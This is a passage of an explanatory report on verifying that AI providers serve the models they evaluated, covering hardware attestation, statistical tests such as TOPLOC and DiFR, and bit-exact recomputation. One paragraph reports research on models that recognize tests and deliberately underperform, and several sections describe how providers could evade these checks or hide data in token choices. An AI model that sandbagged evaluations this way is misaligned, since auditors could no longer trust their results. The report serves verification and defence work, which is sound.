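The overhead for the single prompt looks high because the program spends 27 seconds hashing the 15 gigabytes of weights, which a server would need to do only once each time it starts. The statistics take much longer because the multiset hash is more complex than the simple computation on each record. In a separate test, a version based on elliptic curves cut the hashing overhead by nearly half.

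The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols for possible attacks, and confirmed that it met their security goals. Their model assumes that the hardware works as specified and excludes side channels and physical attacks.

The experiments are much smaller than frontier training. The researchers trained only the small GPT-2 and fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their design assumes that a model fits in one GPU's memory, and they leave attested training across many machines to future work. For now, the chain for a large closed model would therefore have to start with the finished weights, and the provider's account of the training data would remain unverified.

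### What breaks the chain

If the provider fine-tunes or quantizes the model after the evaluation, the new weights have a new hash and the old score no longer applies to them. The provider can rerun the evaluation to get a score for the new weights. Attesting the fine-tuning alone isn't enough, because it shows what the provider did to the model but not how the model's behaviour changed. An automated benchmark is quick to rerun, as the 20 minutes for MMLU suggest, but human testing can take weeks to repeat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns that providers may change their models more often than auditors can test them.

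*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, concludes that an organization using a provider's model has to keep auditing its system rather than certify it once. It recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces a redirect or retirement, or the model's fingerprint changes. An attested hash of the weights would be a more reliable trigger because it doesn't depend on an announcement. The hash would also change if the provider trained a new version to imitate the old one on the questions auditors usually ask. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an outsider may not be able to detect such a change through the API, even with unlimited queries.

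A hash of the weights won't reveal a new system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall list other changes it would miss, including new safety filters, tools, search systems and limits on computation. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) documents a model whose stated context window grew from 1,048,576 tokens in preview to 1,310,720 in production, so tests of the preview might not have covered the longest inputs the production service accepts. The inference attestations in *PAL*M* have no separate entry for a system prompt, tools or sampling settings.

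The fix is to measure these parts together with the model, both during the evaluation and in the deployed service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. For each application, a TEE signs a record that covers the original file, the cleaned-up text given to the model, the model, the scoring rubric and prompt template, and the resulting assessment. An appeal board could then check that the agency used the declared rubric, without revealing it to applicants. A chat service could do the same with its system prompt, hashing the template instead of the completed prompt so that inserting today's date doesn't change the hash.

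Safety filters also need attestation, since a provider could test a model with a filter and serve it without one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) places a publicly known filter inside a measured program that handles all inputs and outputs of a private AI agent, including its tool use. Each answer comes with an attestation of this program and a hash of the request and answer. This shows the user that the filter ran without revealing the agent.

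Attestation can cover the list of tools a model can use and the code that calls them, but a search engine or database outside the TEE may return different results after the evaluation. A signed log of what the tool returned would help in investigating a bad answer but wouldn't keep the earlier evaluation valid.

Measuring more components also makes the chain break more often. If every minor software update invalidated the score, customers might start ignoring the warnings. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring disclosure or a new evaluation when a model gains certain capabilities, its behaviour drifts or certain components change. Attestation can detect the component changes, but detecting new capabilities or behavioural drift requires testing the model again.

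Attestation doesn't make a weak benchmark more informative, because, as *AI Identity* (2026) observes, a TEE will run whatever code it receives. For example, when Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 ToxicChat prompts outside the enclave, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama gave toxic replies to 10, 12 and 11 of them. Counts this low would typically vary by about three from one random set of prompts to another, so these results don't show which version is safest. Only 1.78% of the prompts, or about nine in 500, tried to trick the model into ignoring its safety training. A provider could publish a genuine attestation of a good score even though the benchmark barely tested how the model handles such attempts.

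Attestation can prevent some misuse of a good benchmark. A provider might run a test repeatedly with different random seeds and publish the best score. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor has to send the questions to each new TEE, so the provider can't repeat the test alone. If the questions were public, the provider could do so unless the rules required it to register each run in advance. The provider might also have trained the model on the questions. In principle, a TEE could search the training data for them and attest to the result without revealing the data. *PAL*M* does not define this operation, but its design allows new operations to be added.

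The hardest case is a model that behaves differently under test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability from the auditor. The weights are the same before and after the test, so every attestation check still passes. Attestation can remove some of the cues that reveal a test. If the auditor tests the model with the same measured software and system prompt as the public service, the provider's program can't switch to a special test mode. But the model may still recognize a test from the questions themselves, and attestation can't make the questions realistic. Signed answers from ordinary use can reveal the difference later, if a user receives an answer that the audit suggested the model would never give.

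## Statistical tests against a reference copy

A verifier who holds a copy of the provider's model can check answers without trusting any chip maker. The simplest tests use only the text an API returns, but they need a lot of it. Checking takes far less work if the provider discloses the random seed behind each answer or saves a few of the model's internal values. An honest provider's answers vary with the hardware and the load, so all these tests must allow for some difference and can raise false alarms.

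### Comparing the text alone

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares an API with a reference copy by sending both the same prompts many times. If both run the same model with the same settings, the two collections of answers should differ no more than two collections from the reference copy would. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or know about the test.

To compare two answers to the same prompt, the researchers count the positions at which both have the same token. They then compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

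MMD = (average similarity of two API answers) + (average similarity of two reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an API answer and a reference answer).

Suppose every answer is one word. The reference copy answers "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, while the API answers "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.58, two API answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and an API answer with probability 0.54. The MMD is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.58 + 0.52 − 1.08 = 0.02. It would be zero if the proportions were the same.

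Chance makes the measured distance differ from zero even for identical models. To find out by how much, Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference copy and measured the distance between the samples in each pair. An API fails if its distance from the reference copy is larger than 95% of those distances, so an honest API should fail about 5% of the time.

In their simulations, they used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each. With these 250 answers, the test detected modified models, including quantized and watermarked ones, with a median probability of 77.4%. The results varied greatly from one model to another:

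| Model | 4-bit copy detected | 8-bit copy detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 9B, the test does little better than chance even when every answer comes from a 4-bit copy. The distance also depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it cannot distinguish two models with the same frequencies, even if they combine the tokens into different sentences.

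In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies for four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of its model in at least five of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failure doesn't show what the provider changed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference copy as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also unusually similar to one another, so the cause may have been a sampling setting instead of a different model. Together AI, one of only two companies that disclosed changes of this kind, said that it quantized models, yet it passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

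### Rare and slight substitutions

The provider that serves 5% of requests from a 4-bit copy is much harder to catch this way. If a share ε of the answers comes from another model, the distance shrinks with the square of that share:

MMD(mixture) = ε² × MMD(full replacement).

If only 5% of the API's answers in the tea example came from the altered model, the API would answer "tea" 69.5% of the time. The distance would be 0.00005, which is 1/400 of the 0.02 for a full replacement. Random error in the measured distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the verifier would need about 400 times as many. If 250 answers are enough to detect a full replacement, detecting a 5% substitution takes about 100,000, plus the same number from the reference copy.

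Collecting 100,000 short answers would cost only $56 at the most expensive endpoint in the 2024 audit, where the 250 answers cost 14 cents. But with 25 prompts, the verifier would have to send each one 4,000 times, and a provider could easily notice the repetition and route those requests to the 8-bit model. A test this sensitive would also pick up harmless differences between serving programs. Cai and colleagues warn that these differences can cause false results even at ordinary sample sizes.

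Cai and colleagues tested random mixing with 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized copy.

Other text-based tests also have trouble detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, and the classifiers identified the right version 49% to 52% of the time. The same method had previously told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores also barely changed. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits.

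Some APIs return log probabilities, which show the likelihood the model assigned to each token and its main alternatives. These give much more information per answer than the text does, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But the values vary between GPU types and serving programs, and Cai and colleagues don't propose a threshold or give an error rate. In March 2025, OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens at each position and Anthropic returned none. A provider can avoid this check by no longer offering log probabilities.

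### Fingerprints of the model's activations

A provider willing to modify its serving software can save some of the model's activations for each answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Prime Intellect, presents a compact way to do this. The method is intended for networks of independent providers that check one another's work and pay penalties for cheating.

TOPLOC uses the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its scores for the next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, storing the full lists for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values for every 32 new tokens, because rounding affects them least. Small values often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny rounding difference can change them completely. In tests with 2,000 prompts, the exponents (a number's rough size) of the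 128 largest values matched exactly in 99.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 values.

Storing each number's position and value directly would take 6 bytes per number, or 768 bytes for all 128. TOPLOC instead treats each pair as a point and stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. If there were only two points, with the value 5 at position 2 and the value 11 at position 4, the line y = 3x − 1 would pass through both, and the provider would send just the coefficients 3 and −1. A verifier who knows the positions can put 2 and 4 into the formula to recover the values. For 128 points, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, or 256 bytes. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo m, which is chosen so that no two positions have the same remainder. Sending m as well brings the total to 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

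To check an answer, the verifier runs the prompt and the answer through the reference copy in a single pass and finds the 128 largest values in the hidden state. It then evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with the values it found. If the provider used another model, many of the positions will differ, and the polynomial will give meaningless values there.

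The comparison treats the exponent of each number separately from its mantissa, which holds the digits. In the published algorithm, an answer computed in the 16-bit format BF16 fails if

- more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or
- the mantissas of the remaining values differ by more than 10 on average, or
- the median difference between those mantissas is more than 8.

BF16 mantissas run from 0 to 127, so two unrelated ones would differ by about 43 on average. In honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software, the worst results were 28 mismatched exponents, a mean mantissa difference of 6.3 and a median mantissa difference of 4.

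Ong and colleagues report no errors. In a test with 2,000 prompts and up to 2,048 new tokens per answer, the verifier accepted every answer from the right model and rejected every answer from three other models. It also rejected all answers written under a secretly altered system prompt, including one that told the model to praise tacos. A 32-bit verifier rejected every 16-bit answer, while a 16-bit verifier accepted 32-bit answers. Accepting them is harmless because the provider used higher precision than it promised.

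However, the experiments didn't include a 4-bit copy or compression of the KV cache, which stores attention data from earlier tokens. The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was small enough that Ong and colleagues doubt TOPLOC can reliably detect it across different hardware.

Verification is faster than generation because the reference copy processes a finished answer in the same way as a prompt. Ong and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the speed-up at up to 100 times. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of three to five times in practice. The lower figure is safer for planning because a busy server already generates many answers in parallel, which leaves less of the GPU's capacity unused.

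A more serious weakness is that TOPLOC doesn't check which model generated the text. A provider could generate the answer with a 4-bit copy, pass the finished text through the 8-bit model once, and save that model's activations. The fingerprint would be genuine, so the answer would pass. The provider would have to run both models, but the single pass costs less than generating the answer with the 8-bit model.

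### Replaying the random choices

To close this gap, the verifier can check the choice of each token. Many serving programs choose tokens by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. For token i, the total is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, T the temperature (which controls how random the choice is) and gᵢ the noise. The noise comes from a seed. If the provider and verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise, and rounding is the only honest reason for their choices to differ.

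Token-DiFR, the main method proposed by Karvonen and colleagues, measures the size of each disagreement. If v is the token the verifier would have chosen and c the token the provider reported, the score is

min(z_v − z_c, Δ),

where Δ is a cap that prevents a few extreme values from dominating the average. Suppose that T is 1, "tea" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and "coffee" has a score of 1.9 and noise of 0.5. The verifier gets totals of 2.3 and 2.4 and chooses "coffee". If the provider reported "tea", the score is 0.1, which rounding might explain. A reported token with a total of −1.6 would score 4.0, which rounding could hardly explain.

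The verifier averages the score over many tokens, because most tokens match even when the provider is cheating. In tests with three models, honest runs usually chose the same token as the verifier at 97% to 99% of positions, and the 4-bit copies did so at 92% or 93%.

The table shows the smallest group of tokens tested that gave an AUC above 0.99 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUC is the probability that a group of tokens from a wrong set-up scores higher than a group from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

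| Change by the provider | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 tokens | 1 token |
| 8-bit KV cache | 3,000 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 tokens | Not reached with 16 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not reached with 10,000 | Not reached with 16 |

Activation-DiFR fingerprints activations, as TOPLOC does, but compresses them with a random projection. The provider and verifier generate the same random matrix from a shared seed and use it to reduce the thousands of activations for each token to a few numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the provider's numbers are far from the verifier's, the full activations were too.

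Activation-DiFR needs fewer bytes than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. When the provider and verifier used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit KV cache with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. With matching GPUs, both needed less than one byte per token. But Activation-DiFR shares TOPLOC's weakness, since a provider can generate the text with another model and then use the right model to produce the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it together with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

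Seeds make the test harder to cheat. Without one, the verifier can still measure cross-entropy, which is how improbable the provider's tokens are on average under the reference copy. A 4-bit copy tends to produce slightly less probable tokens, but a provider can hide this by lowering the sampling temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still worked. To pass Token-DiFR reliably with text from the 4-bit copy, a provider would have to replace every token that the 8-bit model would not have chosen. Song points out that this would be legitimate speculative sampling, in which a faster model drafts text and the full model checks it.

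Token-DiFR doesn't require changes to vLLM, but the provider has to let customers set the seed and disclose its sampling method. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested Token-DiFR with speculative sampling, which may need a different check for each version and extra records from the server.

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) needs no seed, so anyone with an open-weight model can use Token-DiFR at temperature zero today. But a provider could serve those requests honestly and cheat on the rest.

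### Thresholds and false alarms

The threshold for rejecting an answer depends on how much honest answers vary. A verifier can run the model on several types of GPU and with different software, then set the threshold just above the differences it observes. Including more set-ups protects more honest providers from being rejected, but it also makes small changes harder to detect. That is why Token-DiFR had trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

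In the data for this model, an honest provider can also score worse than a cheating one. A provider running the right weights and precision on Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM averaged 0.06, while a 4-bit copy on vLLM averaged 0.05. The 4-bit copy also chose more tokens that the verifier's sampling filter excluded entirely, but these averages leave those tokens out. Karvonen and colleagues removed the Hugging Face runs from their honest set because they considered the difference too large to treat as noise. Other verifiers might disagree, so a contract should state which hardware and software count as honest.

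The same problem appeared when they tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and compared about 500,000 tokens per company with a 16-bit reference copy. Groq's and SiliconFlow's scores were consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, but the researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A score above the threshold therefore doesn't prove that a company quantized the model.

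TOPLOC's lack of errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after looking at the errors in some of the same experiments. Even if they had fixed the thresholds in advance, zero false alarms in 2,000 answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, a network that checked a million honest answers would produce about 1,500 false alarms. If false alarms cost the provider money, dishonest customers may also try to trigger them by searching for prompts that make rounding errors unusually large. Ong and colleagues leave this attack to future work.

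A single alarm is weak evidence if cheating is rare. Suppose a test catches every answer from the wrong model and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one answer in a thousand comes from the wrong model, only about 9% of the flagged answers do. With the 5% substitution, 84% do. A verifier should therefore look at the share of answers flagged before accusing anyone. If the provider and verifier can make their arithmetic match exactly, they don't need a tolerance.

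### How many answers reveal the 4-bit copy

The earlier figure of 59 answers for a 95% chance of detection assumes a perfect test. Real tests need more answers because of false alarms. With about 1,000 tokens per answer, Token-DiFR separated 4-bit from honest output almost perfectly for Qwen3-30B-A3B, even when the verifier allowed at most 1% false alarms.

If the verifier wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and catches every 4-bit answer, the expected share of flagged answers is

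0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%,

compared with 1% for an honest provider. Suppose the verifier checks 180 answers and accuses the provider if at least six are flagged. This catches the cheating provider 96% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest one 1% of the time. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking these 180,000 tokens would cost less than a dollar.

This estimate is somewhat optimistic. The experiments compared the 4-bit copy with a 16-bit reference, but the verifier here needs to distinguish it from an 8-bit model, which may be closer to it. Karvonen and colleagues also drew each group of tokens at random from many answers. Tokens from one answer have more in common, so 1,000 of them probably carry less information than 1,000 from many answers. Shorter answers would weaken the test further.

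The verifier should score each answer separately instead of averaging over all of them. If the 4-bit copy, which averaged 0.05, wrote 5% of the answers, it would raise the overall average by only 0.0025. One honest set-up, which ran the same model on A100 GPUs instead of the verifier's H200s, averaged 0.02, eight times as much, so an ordinary difference in hardware would hide the substitution in an overall average. Separate scores make the 4-bit copy's answers stand out because its errors are concentrated in those few answers.

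| Test | What the provider must supply | Answers needed to notice the 5% | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text only | About 100,000 | Recognize the repeated prompts |
| Token-DiFR | Text, control of the seed, sampling method | About 180 | Treat temperature-zero or other recognizable tests differently |
| Activation-DiFR alone | Text and saved activations | About 60, if false alarms are negligible | Let the 4-bit copy write the text and the 8-bit model produce the fingerprint |

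In the two DiFR tests, the verifier can check answers to ordinary requests, so it doesn't have to send recognizable test prompts. The provider must record the seeds and activations for every answer before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, the provider could serve most customers from the 4-bit copy and prepare good records only for the sample.

### Who can hold the reference copy

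Customers of closed models can't run any of these tests themselves. Song objects that they have neither the weights nor the hidden context and sampling seed that TOPLOC and DiFR require. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit and propose their methods for open-weight models and for providers that want to check their own systems. Such self-checks have some value, because a provider may not know that its servers are faulty. Their paper cites a bug at Anthropic that lowered answer quality for weeks before anyone found it.

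A customer without a reference copy can instead compare the API's current answers with ones collected earlier, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This could reveal that a provider has switched to a 4-bit copy, but not that it has served 5% of its answers from one from the beginning.

An auditor could hold the reference copy for everyone else. Customers would send it signed copies of their requests and the answers they received, and the provider would supply the hidden prompts, seeds and activations. If the auditor checks 1% of answers and each check runs three to five times as fast as generation, it needs only 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing used to generate all the answers. But few companies would want to give another organization a copy of their most valuable model.

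A second machine with hardware attestation could take the auditor's place. The provider would encrypt its weights so that only a measured checking program could read them, as in the attested audits by Schnabl and colleagues. The program would hash the weights, rerun the sampled requests, and publish the hash and the number of answers that failed. Outsiders could read the program's source code without seeing the weights or anyone's conversations. If the same hash appeared in an attested evaluation, customers would have statistical evidence that the served model was the one evaluated.

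With this arrangement, only the checking machine needs attestation. The provider could keep its existing servers, even those with chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which, as Song notes, confidential-GPU attestation doesn't cover. But answers from a different type of chip would vary more, so the threshold would have to be looser. The difference between A100 and H200 GPUs was already enough to hide small changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, and nobody has published similar measurements for TPUs.

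The provider could also cheat by telling the checking machine it used a different system prompt, or by leaving out answers that would fail. To prevent this, the provider should sign a hash of the complete context with every answer, and customers or an auditor should choose the sample from their own records. The checking machine also has the usual weaknesses of attested hardware. A break-in would expose the weights and make every later result unreliable, though customers could still compare new answers with their earlier ones.

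## Bit-exact recomputation when no chip is trusted by both sides

An attested checking machine is useful only if both sides trust the company that made its chips. Two rival states that agree to limit AI development may find no company they both trust. Suppose one state owns a data centre and tells the other what it runs there. The other state wants evidence that the machines did the declared work and nothing else.

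Attestation is weak evidence here, both because the owner can attack its own chips and because the owner may fear that foreign chips contain hidden circuits that leak its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which found no single method sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could tamper with a purchased circuit design, alter individual transistors or swap a piece of silicon inside the package, and no software update would undo these changes.

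Purpose-built monitoring hardware is years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. A chip that securely counts its own operations, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that inspectors should aim to detect tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because no hardware can realistically resist every attack by a state.

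The verifier reruns a declared request on hardware of its own choosing and compares the results, so it doesn't have to trust the owner's chips. The comparison should be exact, because any tolerance gives a dishonest provider room to hide something. When two tokens have almost equal scores, for example, the provider can choose between them to encode a secret message and blame rounding for the mismatch. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier measurements that a tolerant check lets through about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 GPUs, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the provider controls every answer.

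### What the provider has to record

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that ordinary inference usually gives the same results to the last bit when rerun under the same conditions. The tests used unmodified serving software on rented NVIDIA GPUs, with no special settings. In one test, seven GPU products each processed the same 1,134-token prompt ten times, and each product gave identical internal values every time. Two versions of the A100 also matched each other, as did the H100 and H200, which use the same matrix units. Products with different matrix units gave different values.

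The exceptions came from kernels that let parallel threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. One quantized version of Qwen3-8B gave different results from run to run with such a kernel, but identical results with another. Cankaya found this problem only in certain kernels for integer-quantized models, but results probably vary for other reasons too. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt repeatedly on an H100 and got more than one answer until they switched off the default attention software. Both sides would therefore need to test the exact software before agreeing to rely on it.

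For software that passes, the provider has to record five things:

- the GPU product
- the exact weights, in the precision it serves
- how the GPUs divide the model, for prompts and for replies
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

The verifier also needs the sampling settings and random seed, which Cankaya leaves out of the list because they don't affect rounding.

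The first four items rarely change while a service is running, but the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. Batch size matters because NVIDIA's software chooses a kernel based on the shape of the matrices. While the server generates replies, each request usually adds one row to the matrix, so a batch of 12 has 12 rows. Changing the number of rows can change the kernel and therefore the rounding. The server needs to record only one whole number per pass for the batch size. If it processes prompts and replies in the same pass, it must also record each request's phase and length.

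The words in the other requests in the batch never affected the result in Cankaya's tests. A verifier can therefore recompute one request without seeing the others, as long as it knows how many there were. This doesn't hold for every 8-bit model. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that some 8-bit formats scale all the activations in a batch by a common factor that depends on their values. A provider using such a format would have to record the whole batch or switch to a format that scales each token separately.

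Cankaya suggests that the provider keep a hash of one late result instead of storing every intermediate value. This result could be the last layer's activations for the final token of a long text. Almost any earlier change in the computation would alter it and therefore the hash. Like TOPLOC's fingerprints, this hash doesn't show which model wrote the text, so the verifier should also replay the random choice of each token.

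An honest provider's answers should match exactly, so 59 random checks would again give a 95% chance of catching the provider with the secret 4-bit copy. One mismatch shows that the record is wrong, but not which part, because an incorrect batch size could cause the same failure as incorrect weights.

### Emulating a GPU's rounding on a CPU

A verifier could rerun requests on the same GPU product, but may not have or trust that product. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor.

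The program first has to imitate the GPU's matrix units. On an A100, a matrix unit adds eight products to a running total in one operation. It lines all the numbers up with the largest one, cuts off any digits that fall outside a fixed window, and adds what remains. Suppose the window has four decimal digits and the numbers are 1000, 0.6 and 0.6. The matrix unit cuts both small numbers to zero and gets 1000. A processor that adds them one at a time, rounding to four digits after each addition, gets 1001 and then 1002. The program uses the matrix unit's method, with the A100's actual window of 26 binary digits.

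GPUs also compute exponentials and square roots with built-in approximations that differ slightly from the standard results. Cankaya ran these operations on real GPUs for every possible input and saved the outputs, so the emulator can look them up without a GPU.

Finally, the emulator must follow the order in which each kernel combines its partial sums. This order is visible in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernel library. The standard library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how it chooses kernels. Cankaya therefore queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape and stored the results in a catalogue. Each catalogued kernel uses one of four orders.

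The emulator's main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

| Test | GPU | Values that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, CUTLASS | A100, L40, L40S and H100 | None |
| Attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | None of about 71 million |
| Whole model, 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | None |
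| Feed-forward block, cuBLAS, 100 tokens | H100 | 37.9% in one matrix product |

The failure on the H100 comes from a family of closed kernels that cuBLAS sometimes uses for texts under 250 tokens. Cankaya calls this an edge case because it disappears with longer texts. The failure may matter more in practice than that suggests, because the matrices have few rows whenever a server generates replies, however long the text is. The emulator results in the table are for texts processed in a single pass, so they don't show how often the failure occurs during generation.

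The emulator also covers only inference on NVIDIA chips with dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most frontier models are mixtures of experts. Several of these models gave exactly the same results when rerun on real GPUs, even with about 120,000 tokens of context, and Cankaya argues that emulating them would require no new kinds of arithmetic. Training is harder because it uses more kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

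Without emulation, a verifier with different GPUs would miss some kinds of cheating. Cankaya replayed A100 computations on H100s after changing one setting at a time. Changing the attention software caused differences 5 to 10 times as large as those from the hardware alone. Using the wrong batch size caused differences about as large as those from the hardware, so the verifier could not have detected it. An approximate comparison would miss extra requests hidden in a batch for the same reason.

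Random sampling keeps the cost of emulation manageable. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and a daily sample of 3,200 requests, each with 6,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, recomputing them takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Doing this many operations in a day would take about three large server processors, or about 30 if emulation makes the work ten times slower. If 0.1% of the records were false, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The most demanding case considered, with ten times as many requests, each 100,000 tokens long, would require about 2,750 processors with the same tenfold slowdown.

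The 96% figure depends on each sampled request having an independent chance of being false. Cankaya's example takes the 3,200 requests from only 50 batches. If a provider falsified whole batches, the chance that those 50 included a false one would be only about 5%. The verifier can avoid this without extra computation by taking each request from a different batch.

### Making the batch size irrelevant

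A provider can also use batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. The provider then doesn't need to record batch sizes, and a customer who reruns a request on an identical system gets the same bits.

The first versions were slow. *LLM-42* describes a server that was handling ten ordinary requests when it received an eleventh that needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to switch to batch-invariant kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

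Much of the slowdown comes from using one conservative kernel for each operation in every situation. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results often change only because the serving program switches kernels when the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that influence the choice of kernel and fixes them in advance. For one 70-billion-parameter model, it was enough to fix three values for attention and three for combining results across GPUs.

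A simpler approach is to keep the shape of the batch constant. *CoRun* (2026) uses kernels that give the same result as long as the shape stays the same, whatever the other requests contain. It processes prompts one at a time and adds empty slots during generation to keep the batch size constant. Qi and colleagues' BlockLock processes prompts together but always uses the same number of rows, padded to a fixed width.

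| Method | Latency compared with normal serving | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant mode of vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 times | Xin and colleagues |
| Deterministic mode of SGLang, another serving program | 1.6 to 6.3 times | Xin and colleagues |
| Detent | 1.01 to 1.22 times | Xin and colleagues |
| A system modelled on CoRun | 3.1 to 3.3 times | Qi and colleagues |
| BlockLock with fixed rows | 1.005 to 1.008 times | Qi and colleagues |

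The first three rows give latency per output token, and the last two give the time for a whole job. The highest figures for vLLM and SGLang come from overloaded servers where requests kept piling up. At loads that each mode could sustain, the vLLM and SGLang modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the cases tested. BlockLock's overhead looks tiny partly because its baseline is ordinary PyTorch batching instead of a fast serving program. BlockLock was about 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

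Repeatability doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Xin and colleagues gave the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K mathematics test to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of load. The normal server's final answer changed on 33 problems, while its accuracy stayed close to 94%. Detent's accuracy was about the same, and its answers changed only when the researchers changed its fixed values. The provider has to disclose those values, and a verifier also needs the same GPUs and software, since Detent's results match only within one deployment.

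DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels in production for its V4 models. According to Cankaya, the company reports very little overhead.

Batch-invariant kernels give the same answer whatever the batch size, so a provider can add undeclared requests to a batch without leaving any trace for inspectors in the results of the declared ones. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size.

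That would expose only some hidden requests. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting prompt processing once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens. During generation, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results. A provider that knew when this happened could declare four requests and run five. Inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with what the machines could have done in the time.

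### Recording what enters and leaves the building

Recomputation can check only the records that the provider hands over, so a dishonest provider could leave out its secret work or replace real records with invented ones. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a "Secure Gateway Device" on every network link between the data centre and the outside world.

An incoming request first reaches the edge of the data centre, where a gateway removes its internet encryption. It then passes through the device and continues to the servers. The answer takes the same path in reverse, and the device processes it in three steps:

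1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as certain port numbers, because they could carry hidden messages.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry messages either.
3. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.

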